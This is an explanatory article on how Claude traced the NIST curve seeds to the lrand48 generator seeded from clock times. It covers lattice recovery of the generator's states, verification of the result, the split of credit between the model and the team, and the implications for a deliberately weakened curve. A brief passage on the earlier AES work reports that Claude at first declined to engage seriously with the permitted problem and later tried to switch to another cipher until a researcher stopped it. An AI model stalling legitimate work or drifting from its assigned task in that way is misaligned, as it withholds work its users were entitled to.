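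The four missing base points show that the program changed between 18 May and 8 August 1997. The seeds still came from the same C-library generator, started from the clock in the same way, but Claude could not trace the later points to FreeLIP's generator. The programmer may have replaced FreeLIP with another library, or kept it and started its generator differently.

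## How did Claude get from the published seeds to the generator?

People who believed the passphrase story tried to work out what Solinas might have typed. According to Antipov, Claude instead asked what kind of late-1990s code could have left a mathematical trace in the published seeds. Owen, who gives the fullest account of the steps, says Claude guessed that the program had used one of the random number generators in the C libraries of the time.

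This was a reasonable guess because C was a common language for heavy calculation on Unix machines, and its libraries came with generators that a program could call in one line. Public seeds did not need the better sources of randomness that the NSA had, though the existence of those sources may have made an ordinary library function seem unlikely.

The guess was also much easier to test than a sentence, which a searcher had to get exactly right. Successive outputs of a linear congruential generator are related to each other, so if a seed consists of such outputs, you can look for the relation in the seed itself without knowing when the program started or how many candidates it had tried.

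Claude therefore wrote a scanner, a program that tested whether pieces of each seed looked like consecutive outputs of a C-library generator. C libraries typically offered the functions rand and random and the drand48 family, and a programmer could fill a 160-bit seed with whole outputs or with one byte from each. InternetUA's *Claude розкрив таємницю АНБ за 30 хвилин* (2026) reports 34 combinations of generator and piece of data. InternetUA took its story from another news outlet, which had relied on a third, so the exact figure is less certain than the rest of the account. But a few generators and a few ways of cutting up their output would give about that many.

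### The zero bits

Claude noticed that in some seeds every 32-bit word began with a zero. Owen doesn't say whether the scanner found this or Claude saw it in the numbers directly. It is easy to see in the printed seeds, where a word begins with a zero bit exactly when its first hexadecimal digit is 7 or lower. These are the first digits of the words in all ten NIST seeds:

| Curve | First digit of each word | All five 7 or lower? |
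|---|---|---|
| P-192 | 3, C, E, D, E | no |
| P-224 | B, 9, D, A, 6 | no |
| P-256 | C, 8, 6, 1, 8 | no |
| P-384 | A, A, 1, 6, 7 | no |
| P-521 | D, 2, 9, 3, A | no |
| B-163 | 8, 5, D, 7, E | no |
| B-233 | 7, 7, 0, 4, 0 | yes |
| B-283 | 7, 7, 2, 2, 0 | yes |
| B-409 | 4, 5, 7, 4, 4 | yes |
| B-571 | 2, 3, 4, 0, 7 | yes |

lrand48's 31-bit outputs would leave these zeros, and SHA-1 would not. The pattern was therefore evidence against the passphrase story as well as for a library generator.

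Generators other than lrand48 could also produce these zeros. The C function random, for example, also returns 31 bits and would leave the same zero at the top of each word. To tell the two apart, one has to check whether each word in a seed follows from the previous one under a given generator's rule.

All four seeds with the pattern belong to binary curves, a fact some of the shorter accounts omit. Human Coders News' *Claude retrouve l'origine des seeds des courbes NIST utilisées par ECDSA* (2026) names only the five prime curves and says that Claude identified the generator from a signature in the high-order bits. The P-256 seed does not have that signature, because its first word begins with C. InternetUA correctly places the signature in the binary curves.

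Claude found the generator through a visible pattern in the seeds for the binary curves, which hardly anyone uses. Valsorda joked that "no one uses those, so who cares", but the same generator produced the seeds for the prime curves, which secure much of the web. The prime-curve seeds have no visible pattern. Claude might still have found the generator by testing them one byte at a time, though probably not as quickly.

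### The chance of 1 in 5,810

Anthropic puts the probability of seeing the zeros by chance at 1 in 5,810, according to Owen, who does not explain the calculation. The figure matches, to the last digit, the chance that at least four of the ten NIST seeds would show the pattern if all their bits were random, so Anthropic probably calculated it that way.

The top bit of a random word is zero half the time. A seed has five words, so the chance that all five top bits are zero is (1/2)^5, or 1/32. A set of ten random seeds would have 0.3 seeds with this pattern on average, and most sets would have none.

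There are 210 ways to choose which four of the ten seeds have the pattern. For each choice, the four must have it and the other six must not, so the probability of exactly four is

210 × (1/32)⁴ × (31/32)⁶

which is about 1 in 6,041. Adding the much smaller probabilities of five or more gives 1 in 5,810.

The chance depends heavily on which seeds you count. For the five binary seeds alone, the chance that at least four have the pattern is about 1 in 215,000. If you count the ten NIST seeds plus the five seeds of the other ANSI prime curves, none of which has the pattern, the chance rises to about 1 in 1,000. Counting just the ten NIST seeds is sensible for someone who opens the standard without knowing which curves belong together.

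A probability of 1 in 5,810 is good evidence but not proof, especially when the searcher has tested many ideas. If each of the 34 combinations had a 1 in 5,810 chance of producing a coincidence this striking, the chance that at least one would do so could be as high as 1 in 171. That is still small, and Claude needed the zeros only as a clue to where to look next. The case for lrand48 depends on the recovered states, which are far harder to explain as a coincidence.

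### From bytes to a hidden state

The prime-curve seeds were harder to trace because the program had kept fewer bits from each output. Each word in a binary-curve seed contains 31 of the 48 bits in the generator's state, which leaves 17 unknown bits and 131,072 possible values for them. Each byte in a prime-curve seed contains only 8 of the 48 bits, which leaves 40 unknown bits and about 1.1 trillion possible values.

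The seed also has no position that is always zero, because the program took the eight highest bits that lrand48 returns, and all eight vary.

In total, though, a prime-curve seed has more than enough information to determine the generator's 48-bit state. All 20 of its bytes, or 160 bits, depend on that one state, but the information is spread thinly over many outputs, which makes it difficult to use.

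The toy generator from earlier, which multiplies by 21, adds 7 and keeps the last two digits, has the same problem on a small scale. Suppose an observer knows this rule but sees only the tens digit of each state, starting with 8, 7, 0. The first state must be between 80 and 89, and only 84 and 89 lead to a state in the seventies, namely 71 and 76. Then 71 leads to 98, whose tens digit is 9 rather than 0, while 76 leads to 03, which fits. The three tens digits are therefore enough to show that the first state was 89.

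With two-digit numbers, you can try every possibility. For the real generator, Claude used LLL, a method that Arjen Lenstra (who also wrote FreeLIP), Hendrik Lenstra and László Lovász published in 1982. Owen calls LLL a standard tool for generators that output only part of their state.

LLL works on lattices, which are regular grids of points, often in many dimensions. If you treat 20 successive states of the generator as the coordinates of one point, the points for all the sequences that the rule allows form such a grid. The 20 bytes of a seed are the leading parts of these coordinates, so they give the approximate location of the right point. LLL finds a simpler description of the grid, which makes it possible to identify the grid point in that region without checking the others. The coordinates of that point are the complete states, including the 40 bits that the program discarded each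 time.

If a seed had not come from this generator, there would almost certainly be no grid point in the right place, so the method tests the guess about the generator while recovering the state.

### Running the generator backwards

A recovered state is what the generator held in memory when it produced the seed. To find what it held when somebody started it, Claude ran the generator backwards, which Owen says is as easy as running it forwards.

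Subtracting 11 undoes the addition in each step. Multiplying by a second constant undoes the multiplication, even though the generator has discarded the higher digits of the product. Such a constant often exists in arithmetic with remainders, and it exists here because the generator's multiplier is odd.

In the toy version, multiplying by 81 undoes multiplying by 21, because 21 × 81 = 1,701, which ends in 01. Going back one step from 89 means subtracting 7 to get 82, then multiplying by 81. The result is 6,642, so the previous state was 42, the number that started the sequence.

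Every state of such a generator has exactly one predecessor, so the generator can be run backward without guessing. SHA-1 has no such reverse step, so if Solinas had been right about the hashing, Claude could not have worked back from a seed to the sentence this way.

Claude stepped each recovered state back until it had the form that srand48 produces, with the constant 13070 in the lower 16 bits. The upper 32 bits then gave the clock reading, which for P-256 was in August 1997.

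Finding the constant 13070 proves little by itself. The lower 16 bits of the state cycle through all 65,536 possible values in a fixed order, so stepping back from any state leads to one with the right constant within 65,536 steps. Stepping back from the P-224 seed leads to two false matches, after 9,429 and 74,965 steps, before the true starting state after 140,501. Only the true starting state fits a program that draws 20 bytes for each candidate, and only it gives the April 1998 date.

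The timestamps are much stronger evidence, since all ten prime-curve seeds led back to 1997 or 1998.

### The half hour

An Anthropic employee gave Claude the problem without mentioning the passphrase theory. Faridi, Antipov and InternetUA all report that Claude needed half an hour or less. Antipov and InternetUA give this time for the seeds of the five NIST prime curves, while Faridi gives it for the mystery of the NIST seeds in general.

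None of the three says whether the half hour includes the other discoveries. Claude probably noticed the zeros in the binary seeds during that time, because Owen's account places this before the work on the prime curves. It is less clear when Claude traced those seeds to 1984, or who thought of doubling the timestamps and when. The base points came from a different library's generator, so Claude may well have explained them in separate work, but no published timing shows whether it did.

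Half an hour is believable because the work needed little computation. LLL takes well under a second on a problem of this size, and even the longest walk backwards, for P-224, has only about 140,000 steps. Most of the time must have gone into deciding what to try and writing the programs to try it.

### Was it brute force?

Cook, by contrast, writes in a footnote to his article on the discovery that it "required a lot of brute force". He acknowledges that someone had to be clever to come up with possibilities worth checking, but regards even this as a kind of brute force "at a higher level of abstraction".

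The first part of this does not fit the published steps. Brute force means trying a huge number of possibilities until one works, and Claude avoided it in both places where it might have been necessary. Claude used LLL instead of going through a trillion values for the hidden bits, and ran the generator backwards instead of guessing the starting time.

Brute force could have worked, however. Someone who had guessed the recipe exactly could have done without LLL by starting the generator from each of the 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998 and comparing the first 7,026 candidates of every run with the published seeds. That takes about nine trillion calls to the generator, which a single modern processor core could make in a few hours. The searcher would not have needed to count points on any curve, because the search only compares bytes.

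Cook may have had a search like this in mind. The calculation also shows that computing power was never the main obstacle, since the people looking for a sentence about Jerry had comparable power but were working from the wrong theory.

His second point is more persuasive. If InternetUA's figure is right, Claude tried 34 combinations, and working through a list until something fits is brute force in a loose sense. But that sense would also cover most detective work. The list was short, and it was useful only because the right generator was on it.

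Cook made the remark to argue that the discovery does not imply that language models threaten encryption. He is right, but for a different reason. Claude applied a known attack to a weak generator, and its steps did not involve the elliptic curve discrete logarithm problem. Mathematicians showed in the 1980s how to use lattice methods against linear congruential generators that reveal only part of their state, and lrand48 was already unsuitable for keeping secrets in 1997.

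## How was the reconstruction checked?

For each seed, Claude gave a clock reading and a position in the generator's run, which are much easier to check than to find. To check the P-256 seed, you start the generator from the clock reading 871696354, discard the first 1,841 blocks of 20 bytes, and compare the next block with the 40 hexadecimal digits that NIST printed in 2000. All 160 bits must match. A laptop can do this in a fraction of a second, even for P-224, whose seed comes latest in its run.

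Even a small error in the reconstruction would produce very different bytes. If you start the P-256 run one second later, the first fraction from drand48 is about 0.5602 instead of 0.6894, so the first byte is 143 instead of 176, and the later bytes are wrong too.

A reader can check the reconstruction on a modern computer, without the lost NSA program. Unix-like systems still include the generator, and its documentation, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, gives the constants and explains how srand48 sets the initial state. A modern machine therefore produces the same sequence as one from 1997. The NIST seeds are also public, and Valsorda listed them in his bounty announcement three years before the discovery, so nobody could have adjusted them to fit.

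NIST's checking routine in FIPS 186-2 connects the seeds to the curves in use. You could use it to trace the coefficient in your browser's software to its seed, and then trace the seed to a clock reading. The second step wasn't possible before October 2026.

### The Python code and the Go program

Anthropic's post includes short Python code that regenerates the seeds and the six base points that come from FreeLIP, according to Owen. It also gives the timestamps and the number of candidates in each run, so readers can write their own program instead of trusting Anthropic's. A dishonest program could store the published seeds and print them. Code this short is easy to inspect for that, but a second program written by someone else is a better safeguard.

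Valsorda wrote a program in another language, Go, to verify the claim. It tested the candidates in order instead of only looking up the stated positions. It applied the rules of ANSI X9.62 and the extra limit on the number of points, and listed every candidate that gave an acceptable curve. The six runs contain 21,753 candidates up to the last published seed in each. Only 21 were acceptable, including all ten published seeds.

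For P-192, P-384 and P-521, the published seed is the first acceptable candidate in its run, so anyone can find it from the timestamp and the rules alone. For P-224 and P-256, one also needs the position, because whoever made the curves passed over earlier candidates that would have worked. The recipe reproduces these two seeds exactly but does not fully explain why the program kept them.

Valsorda cared about the result, since he had offered the bounty to clear up doubts about the curves. But his preference could not affect whether the 160 bits matched, and he published his program along with its output.

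Valsorda's appears to be the only independent reproduction described in detail. Cook, for example, credits Valsorda with verifying the results and reports no test of his own. More reproductions would add little for the ten prime-curve seeds, since every correct program gives the same output.

Outside checks would be more useful for the binary curves and the base points, which Valsorda's output does not cover. He mentions the binary curves only in his postscript and does not say that he checked them. So far, no one outside the company seems to have published a confirmation of these results.

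### Could the match be a coincidence?

A long enough list of random numbers will contain almost any number by chance, so the significance of a match depends on how many candidates the recipe could have produced. srand48 uses only 32 bits of the number it receives, which gives 2³² possible starting points. The latest published seed in any run is number 7,026, which is less than 2¹³ (8,192). There are therefore at most 2³² × 2¹³ = 2⁴⁵ combinations of starting point and position, each of which produces one candidate.

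There are 2¹⁶⁰ possible seeds. If a published seed had nothing to do with the generator, the chance that any of these combinations would reproduce it is at most

2⁴⁵ / 2¹⁶⁰ = 2⁻¹¹⁵

or about 1 in 4 × 10³⁴. You would be more likely to win the Powerball jackpot four times in a row with one ticket each time.

The result hardly depends on the limit of 8,192, which might seem to have been chosen after looking at the answer. The generator has only 2⁴⁸ states, and each state determines the next 20 bytes, so all its possible runs together contain at most 2⁴⁸ different candidates. Without the limit, the chance of a match is therefore still at most 2⁻¹¹².

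Claude's failed attempts with other recipes slightly weaken the evidence from the zero bits, but they barely affect the evidence from an exact match. Even if Claude had tried a million recipes, the chance that one would reproduce a given seed by accident would be about 2⁻⁹⁵.

Ten seeds match. Treating them as ten separate coincidences gives a probability of 2⁻¹¹⁵⁰, which is too high because some of the seeds share a starting value. For example, once the P-192 seed has fixed the starting value of its run, the two ANSI seeds from that run each need only a position. Six 32-bit starting values and ten 13-bit positions, 322 bits in total, are enough for the generator to produce all 1,600 bits of the ten published seeds.

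Antipov correctly concludes that an accidental match is practically impossible. The calculation does not require trusting Anthropic, Claude or the NSA.

### The evidence of the dates

The arithmetic does not fully determine when the runs started. The generator regularly passes through other states that srand48 could have set, and after every 16,384 candidates it does so exactly where a new 20-byte block begins. The P-256 seed is therefore both candidate 1,842 of the August 1997 run and candidate 18,226 of a longer run with a different starting value.

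That other starting value would normally look like an arbitrary date, but the six starting values Claude found all fall between 15 May 1997 and 3 April 1998.

The period also fits the history of the curves, since the ANSI committee decided to use random curves after the 1997 attack and NIST published the seeds in January 2000. Valsorda points out that the passphrase story placed the work in 1997 too.

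The dates are a useful check because the matching procedure does not favour them. Claude recovered the states from the bits of the seeds, and the calculation would have worked equally well if the clock readings had been from 1975 or 2040. Dates like those would still have left the generator identified, but they would have put the clock explanation in doubt, roughly as happened with the binary curves.

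### What a match cannot show

The match proves that the ten seeds are output of this generator, but it does not identify who ran the program. Cook writes that Solinas "used a date, not a phrase", as if Solinas had produced the seeds himself, but Solinas had said that Bob Reiter wrote the code. *A Good Day for Cryptography* (Robinson, 2026) attributes the seeds to two NSA engineers, which fits Solinas's account better. The evidence for either man's involvement is still testimony. Solinas was mistaken about how the program worked, but people probably remember which colleague wrote a program better than its details.

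The match also can't prove that the program read the clock, because somebody could have typed in the timestamps by hand and produced the same seeds. Six plausible dates and times make an automatic clock reading the natural explanation, but it is still an inference.

The match also doesn't show why anyone kept a particular run. Somebody might have started the program on other days, disliked the curves it produced and thrown them away. The seeds they kept would still pass every check described here. Antipov similarly says that the finding is not mathematical proof that nobody was looking for a hidden property. Assessing that possibility means asking how many runs an agency could have tried and what it could have gained from choosing among them.

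### How certain are the binary curves?

It is nearly as certain that the generator was used for the four binary curves Claude traced, B-233, B-283, B-409 and B-571. Under this recipe, five bits of each seed are always zero, which leaves 155 bits to match. Again allowing for 2⁴⁵ combinations, the chance that a given seed matches by accident is at most 2⁻¹¹⁰.

An exact match shows what number was passed to srand48, but not where the number came from. For these curves, the date of 17 April 1998 depends on Anthropic's assumption that the program halved the clock reading. Without that assumption, the numbers correspond to February 1984. Reproducing the seeds cannot test the assumption, because the generator receives the same number whether the program halved a correct time or read a wrong one.

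The only evidence for halving is how well the doubled date fits. A computer with a badly set clock is another possible explanation, and it could produce an equally good fit by accident. Doubling a timestamp gives a date in 1997 or 1998 only if the original falls between July 1983 and July 1984, which is one year out of the 28 from 1970 to 1998. If the wrong clock was equally likely to show any date in those 28 years, the chance of this coincidence is about 1 in 28.

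Halving is therefore the better explanation, but these odds are much weaker evidence than odds of 2⁻¹¹⁰. It is about as certain that the four seeds came from lrand48 as that P-256's seed did, but their date is much less certain.

The six base points are harder to assess. Their x coordinates are numbers of up to 192 or 239 bits, so a simple recipe that reproduced them exactly would be very strong evidence. That evidence is weaker the more choices the recipe leaves open, and Owen does not give the starting values for FreeLIP's generator. Readers who want to settle the question can work through Anthropic's Python code.

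### The award

The Anthropic team claimed the bounty on 15 October 2026 at 01:07:51 UTC. Valsorda had more than a day to examine the claim before he and Anthropic published their articles on 16 October. He accepted the claim and awarded the full prize because the team had explained all five seeds of the NIST prime curves.

The winners gave the prize to the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), an American non-profit that runs Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates to websites. Under the bounty's terms, donating the prize tripled it from $12,288 to $36,864. Valsorda also writes the larger sum as "36 Ki$", meaning 36 times 1,024 dollars.

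Robinson, writing for ISRG on 29 October, confirmed the gift and thanked both the winners and the people who had paid for the prize. Amir Omidi had contributed to the bounty and was also on the Anthropic team that claimed it. This doesn't affect whether the seeds match, though it might have looked awkward if the winners had kept the money.

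## How much of the work was Claude's, and how much was done by people?

Anthropic called its announcement *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*, and most of the press also credited Claude. But Valsorda writes in his article that ten people from Anthropic "solved the riddle", and he does not mention Claude by name. Robinson also credits the people, but adds that they "enlisted Claude's help".

The accounts differ partly because they were written about different things. Valsorda was paying out a prize, which somebody has to claim and decide how to spend, while Anthropic was reporting what its model had done. Nobody disputes the basic facts, but the articles could give readers very different ideas of who did what.

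### The task and the division of labour

In October 2026, an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of Claude without mentioning the passphrase story, according to Faridi. The team claimed the bounty early on 15 October, at most two weeks after the first prompt, not counting the time Anthropic employees had already spent looking for the sentence.

The table shows who did each part of the work. "Stated" means Anthropic, Valsorda or someone summarizing their reports says so. "Inferred" means the circumstances make it likely.

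| Work | Who did it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem and giving it to Claude | People at Anthropic | Stated |
| Leaving out the passphrase story | The employee who wrote the prompt | Stated, but not the reason |
| Guessing that a C-library generator made the seeds | Claude | Stated |
| Writing the scanner and noticing the zero bits | Claude | Stated |
| Recovering the generator's states and the dates | Claude | Stated |
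| Explaining the base points of P-192 and several ANSI curves | Claude | Stated |
| Suggesting that the program halved the clock reading | Claude or people | Unknown |
| Writing the Python code for readers | Claude or people | Unknown |
| Checking the result before claiming the bounty | People, perhaps with Claude | Inferred |
| Checking the claim from outside | Valsorda | Stated |
| Writing the announcement | People, perhaps with Claude | Inferred |
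| Claiming the bounty and giving it away | The ten people | Stated |

The inferences are fairly safe. A team would be unlikely to claim a well-known prize without first running such a quick check. Anthropic uses "we" in the announcement and says it took up the question to "settle concerns about ECDSA".

Claude did every step that led to the answer. The guess about the generator mattered most, because a good programmer who knew which one to test could have done the rest with standard tools. Owen, summarizing Anthropic's report, credits Claude with this guess.

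How much credit Claude deserves for the idea depends on the prompt. We know one thing the employee left out of it, but we don't have its full contents. If the employee simply asked how the NSA had made the seeds, the whole idea was Claude's. If the employee asked whether the seeds might have come from an old random number generator, the prompt already contained most of the answer. Owen's account fits the first possibility much better, since Claude would not have had to guess in the second.

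People also kept working after Claude found the generator. Valsorda writes that "we" explored several explanations for why the program skipped some usable candidates, and found none that fit. He doesn't say who "we" were or whether they used Claude for this.

### The ten people

Valsorda and Robinson name the same ten people. In alphabetical order, they are Nicholas Carlini, Paul Crowley, Henry de Valence, Ava Howell, Iain McGinniss, Amir Omidi, Lucy Sweet, Zack Voase, Steve Weis and John Wood. Both list Wood first, perhaps because he did the most, but neither says so or describes what any of the ten did.

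Ten people is a lot for work that took a model half an hour, but some of them may have worked on the binary curves, the base points, the announcement or the earlier search for the sentence.

Two of them had been involved with the question for years. Weis had written the 2023 article that inspired the bounty, and Omidi had put up some of the prize money. Anthropic calls Weis's research "an amateur investigation" in its announcement.

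Before Claude took up the question, Weis had collected the history, and Valsorda had published the seeds in one place, including those of the other ANSI curves and the binary curves. The binary curves turned out to matter, because Claude found the pattern of zero bits in them. There is no account of whether Claude got the seeds from Valsorda's list, from the employee or from the standards.

### Leaving out the passphrase story

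The employee probably left the story out on purpose. Colleagues had already searched for the sentence and failed, and anyone at Anthropic who knew enough to ask about the seeds would probably have heard the story.

Claude's training data very likely included some version of the story, because Valsorda's announcement and the Security Cryptography Whatever podcast episode with Weis about the seeds had both been online since October 2023. If Claude could search the web during the session, it could also have found the story quickly that way.

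Leaving out the story therefore mainly changed the task Claude was given. If the prompt had presented the seeds as hashes of a forgotten joke, Claude might have spent its half hour writing a better password cracker to find the joke, as a person given the same instructions would have. Without the story, the obvious approach was to look at the numbers and ask what kind of program could have produced them.

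This comparison can't show whether the story was what had held everyone back. People searched believing the story and failed, while Claude searched without it and succeeded, so both the searcher and the instructions changed. To separate the two effects, you would also need to know how Claude does with the story and how people do without it.

Many of those who distrusted the seeds after the Snowden leaks in 2013 had probably never heard the story, which circulated mostly by word of mouth until 2023. None of them published the answer either, which is a little evidence that the story was not the only obstacle. However, it is hard to know how many of them seriously looked for a generator. Complaining about the seeds was much easier than investigating them, and there was no prize yet.

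There is no published evidence of Claude working with the story. The Anthropic employees who searched for the sentence may have used Claude, but Owen doesn't mention it.

One success is also weak evidence of how often Claude would succeed. If Claude found the generator in only one session out of ten, the employee would have had a 10% chance of getting the answer on the first attempt and a 65% chance of getting it at least once in ten attempts. A single published success is consistent with that rate, and also with Claude finding the answer every time.

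Measuring the effect of the story would take repeated sessions with otherwise identical prompts. If Claude succeeded 90% of the time without the story and 50% of the time with it, about 20 sessions of each kind would usually be enough to detect the difference. At half an hour each, those 40 sessions would take 20 hours of model time. Detecting a smaller difference would take many more sessions.

### The HAWK and AES attacks

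Claude needed half an hour to trace the seeds, and a computer can check the answer in less than a second. Less than three months earlier, Claude Mythos Preview had needed far longer for two other results in cryptography, which Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes. It took about 60 hours, including verification by the model, to find a faster attack on HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering for use against future quantum computers. It took about a week to find a faster attack on a weakened form of AES, the standard cipher for encrypting data, with 7 rounds of scrambling instead of 10. Each attack cost roughly $100,000. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the AES attack was correct. Anthropic estimates that people spent several hundred hours on that attack, including learning the necessary cryptography and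 preparing the paper, but gives no separate figure for human checking of the HAWK attack.

The AES attack was hard to check because nobody can run it. An attacker would need the encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages under the same key, which would take about a quadrillion years to produce at a billion encryptions a second. The researchers had to follow the argument on paper to check that the method would work and that Claude had counted its steps correctly.

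The count mattered because the result was a claim about speed. Claude had found a way to avoid trying 256 possible values at one stage of the best earlier attack, but the new method made other calculations take longer. After further improvements, Anthropic estimates that the attack is 200 to 800 times faster, depending on how one measures running time. Overlooked computation could have wiped out much of that gain without any test failing. The researchers were also not experts in cryptography, which must have slowed them down.

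The HAWK result was easier to check. Claude reduced the expected number of steps needed to break HAWK's small version from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, which is few enough for a computer to carry out. To test such an attack, you create a key, hide it from the program and see whether the program recovers it. HAWK's designers also helped verify the result, according to The Hacker News (2026), which calls verification the "visible bottleneck" in the July work.

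The seeds are an even simpler case than HAWK, because the right answer had been in print since 2000.

Hours are a poor measure of credit, however. People may well have spent more hours on the AES result than Claude did, but the cryptographer Green (2026), in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results*, described both July results as outputs of Claude Mythos. That is reasonable, because the model came up with the central ideas and people mostly checked them. By the same standard, Claude deserves the credit for tracing the seeds if Anthropic's account of the session is accurate.

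### What Anthropic disclosed about the session

Readers can use the timestamps and code in Anthropic's post to check where the seeds came from, but not to learn how the session went. The details listed in the next table would show that.

| Detail | What it would show | What the coverage gives |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Whether the employee hinted at a generator | It did not mention the passphrase story |
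| Transcript | Where the main ideas came from, and whether anyone stepped in | An outline of the steps |
| Number of attempts | How reliably Claude finds the answer | No figure |
| Tools | Whether Claude could search the web or use several agents | Claude wrote a scanner, and presumably ran it |
| Cost | How much computing the half hour involved | No figure |
| Model's name | Whether outsiders can try the same model | An internal research version of Claude |

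The 34 combinations that one news outlet reported are tests that Claude's scanner ran. All of them could have happened in one session, so 34 is not the number of attempts in this sense.

The cost was probably small. Half an hour at the HAWK attack's average rate of about $1,700 an hour would come to a little over $800. This is only a rough guide, because several agents worked on HAWK at once and the price of running the internal model is unknown.

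Anthropic had disclosed much more in July. It named the model, gave the costs and described the tools. For HAWK, these included mathematical software and access to published research. For AES, Anthropic also released the researcher's prompts, with their spelling mistakes, and the model's written reasoning from the session where it found the main idea. Willison (2026) thought the prompts were the best part of the article.

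Those prompts contained no mathematical ideas, but Claude would probably have given up without them. At first Claude would not seriously work on AES, because it considered an improvement impossible. The researcher wrote that models "tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try", and Claude then rewrote its own instructions to look for new ideas. Later, the researcher stopped it from switching to a different cipher.

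With the seeds, too, Claude might have said the question was unanswerable, or searched for a sentence after all, until the employee told it to try something else. Half an hour leaves less time for this than a week does. Nothing in the published accounts suggests it happened, but a transcript would show whether it did.

Almost everything known about Claude's role comes from Anthropic, which sells access to Claude and benefits when people believe it solved a famous puzzle in half an hour. Valsorda's program confirms where the seeds came from, but it would have given the same output if one of the ten people had found the generator without Claude.

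There are still good reasons to believe the account. The steps attributed to Claude are well within the abilities of a model that had found new attacks on HAWK and AES months earlier. Ten named people, at least one of whom had a long-standing personal interest in the question, let the company credit its model. Anthropic also published unflattering details in July, such as Claude's refusal to engage with the AES problem. Selection is a bigger worry, because companies tend to announce the problems their models solve, and readers rarely learn how many other old puzzles the same model failed to solve.

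Outsiders could test part of the account by giving a capable model the published seeds and asking where the seeds came from. The model would need to have no web access and training data that ends before 16 October 2026, when the answer appeared online. If it found the generator, Anthropic's account would be easier to believe. A failure would prove little, because Anthropic's internal model may be better.

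## Does the finding rule out a deliberately weakened curve?

The suspicion was that NSA mathematicians knew by 1997 of a secret class of elliptic curves on which they could solve the discrete logarithm problem, and that they tried seeds until one gave a curve from that class.

Tracing the seeds to a generator does not by itself rule out a deliberately weakened curve, because the agency could have run the program many times and kept only a run that produced a weak curve. How believable that is depends on how many curves the agency could choose from and how common weak ones were.

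### How large would the weak class have to be?

Koblitz and Menezes did this calculation in 2015, assuming that the NSA could choose the seeds freely. For a 256-bit prime p there are about 2²⁵⁷ essentially different curves, and about one in 2⁸ has a prime number of points. If the NSA could break one in 2⁴⁰ of those, it would have to try about 2⁴⁸ seeds, or 280 trillion, to find a weak curve. There would then be about 2²⁰⁹ weak curves, and Koblitz and Menezes thought it highly unlikely that outside researchers could have missed such a large family since 1997.

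A smaller class of weak curves would be easier to overlook, but its members would be harder to find. For example, the attack published in 1997 breaks curves with exactly p points. For a 256-bit prime p, there are roughly 2¹²⁸ of these, or only one curve in 2¹²⁹, so no agency could find one by trying seeds.

Koblitz and Menezes also had historical reasons for trusting the curves. The NSA's defensive division made them in the 1990s, and almost all the misconduct that Snowden revealed came after 2001, when the division that intercepts communications had gained influence. In 2005 the agency approved P-256 and P-384 for classified American communications, which would have been reckless if it knew the curves were weak. These arguments are reasonable, but outsiders can only partly judge what the NSA knew or would risk. The numerical argument is stronger, although it too relies on a judgement about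 how long a large class of weak curves could stay hidden.

### Bernstein and Lange's shortcut

In 2017, Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange told Koblitz and Menezes that a much smaller class might be enough. Koblitz and Menezes describe the technique in the 2018 version of their paper.

It uses isogenies, which are maps between curves that respect the addition of points. If two curves over the same prime field have the same number of points, there is an isogeny between them. Anyone who can compute it can move a discrete logarithm problem from an apparently strong curve to a weak one and solve it there. So the agency would only need a seed whose curve has the same number of points as some weak curve, rather than a seed that gives a weak curve itself.

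For P-256's prime, there are about 2¹²² primes that could be the number of points on a curve. The agency would make one list of 2⁶¹ prime point counts from seeds and another of the same size from weak curves. The two lists give 2¹²² pairs, enough to expect about one match. Any match will do, whereas matching one particular prime would be hopeless. This is the birthday problem, in which two people in a group of 23 probably share a birthday, even though it is unlikely that any of them shares yours.

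Since only about one curve in 2⁸ has a prime number of points, the agency would have to search about 2⁷⁰ curves. After finding a match, it would take random steps along isogenies from both curves until the two paths met, giving it the map it needed.

Valsorda says the technique uses 70 bits of freedom in the seed to target a class of 2⁶¹ weak curves, which agrees with the paper. Koblitz and Menezes accepted the criticism that they had overstated how technically difficult it was to make a weak curve. But they estimated that the procedure would take at least 2⁸⁶ bit operations, almost certainly too many for the NSA in 1997. They also doubted that the NSA knew of even 2⁶¹ weak curves with a prime number of points that academic researchers had missed.

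The technique also partly overcomes the objection that a weak curve would be weak for everyone, because a foreign service that discovered the weak class would still have to find the member that matched P-256. Intelligence agencies use the term NOBUS, short for "nobody but us", for a back door that only its maker can use. But with only 2⁶¹ curves to check, a well-funded rival could probably find the right one today.

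### Thirty bits of freedom

The October finding removes most of the freedom that both methods need. With the recipe fixed, a designer could choose only when to start the program and which usable curve from the run to publish. Valsorda allows for any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 candidates that give a prime number of points:

63,072,000 × 16 = 1,009,152,000

This is just under 2³⁰, so the designer had slightly less than 30 bits of freedom for each curve. Allowing 16 candidates is generous, because none of the five NIST curves comes later than the fourth acceptable candidate in its run.

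Thirty bits are far too few for Bernstein and Lange's technique. If the agency knew 2⁶¹ weak curves and compared them with all 2³⁰ curves it could have published, it would have 2⁹¹ pairs instead of the 2¹²² needed to expect a match. The chance of a match would be about one in two billion. To expect one, it would need about 2⁹² weak curves and would have to count the points on each. Even at one operation per curve, that would be 64 times the work that Koblitz and Menezes considered infeasible.

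The simpler method, trying seeds until one gives a weak curve, still works if at least about one usable curve in a billion is weak. For P-256's size, that means a class of about 2²¹⁹ weak curves, a thousand times larger than the class Koblitz and Menezes had already found implausible. With a class the size of theirs, an agency that tried all 2³⁰ possibilities would have had only about a one in 1,000 chance of finding a weak curve.

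The NSA probably could not have tried that many in any case. In the six known runs, about one candidate in 1,000 was acceptable, so finding a billion usable curves would take about a trillion candidates. Roughly half of these have no suitable b, leaving 500 billion curves whose points the agency would have to count. At one curve per second, probably faster than any single machine could manage in 1997, counting them would take about 16,000 years. This is not a firm limit, because the agency had many machines and a program can abandon a curve as soon as it finds a small factor in the number of points.

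The dates are further evidence against a search. The runs for P-521, P-256 and P-384 all started within 23 days in August 1997. If the agency had searched two years of timestamps separately for each curve, the chosen times would probably have been more spread out. Three random times in a two-year period would fall this close together only about once in 350 tries. The agency could have restricted its search to those weeks to make the dates look natural, but that would have reduced its freedom by another five bits.

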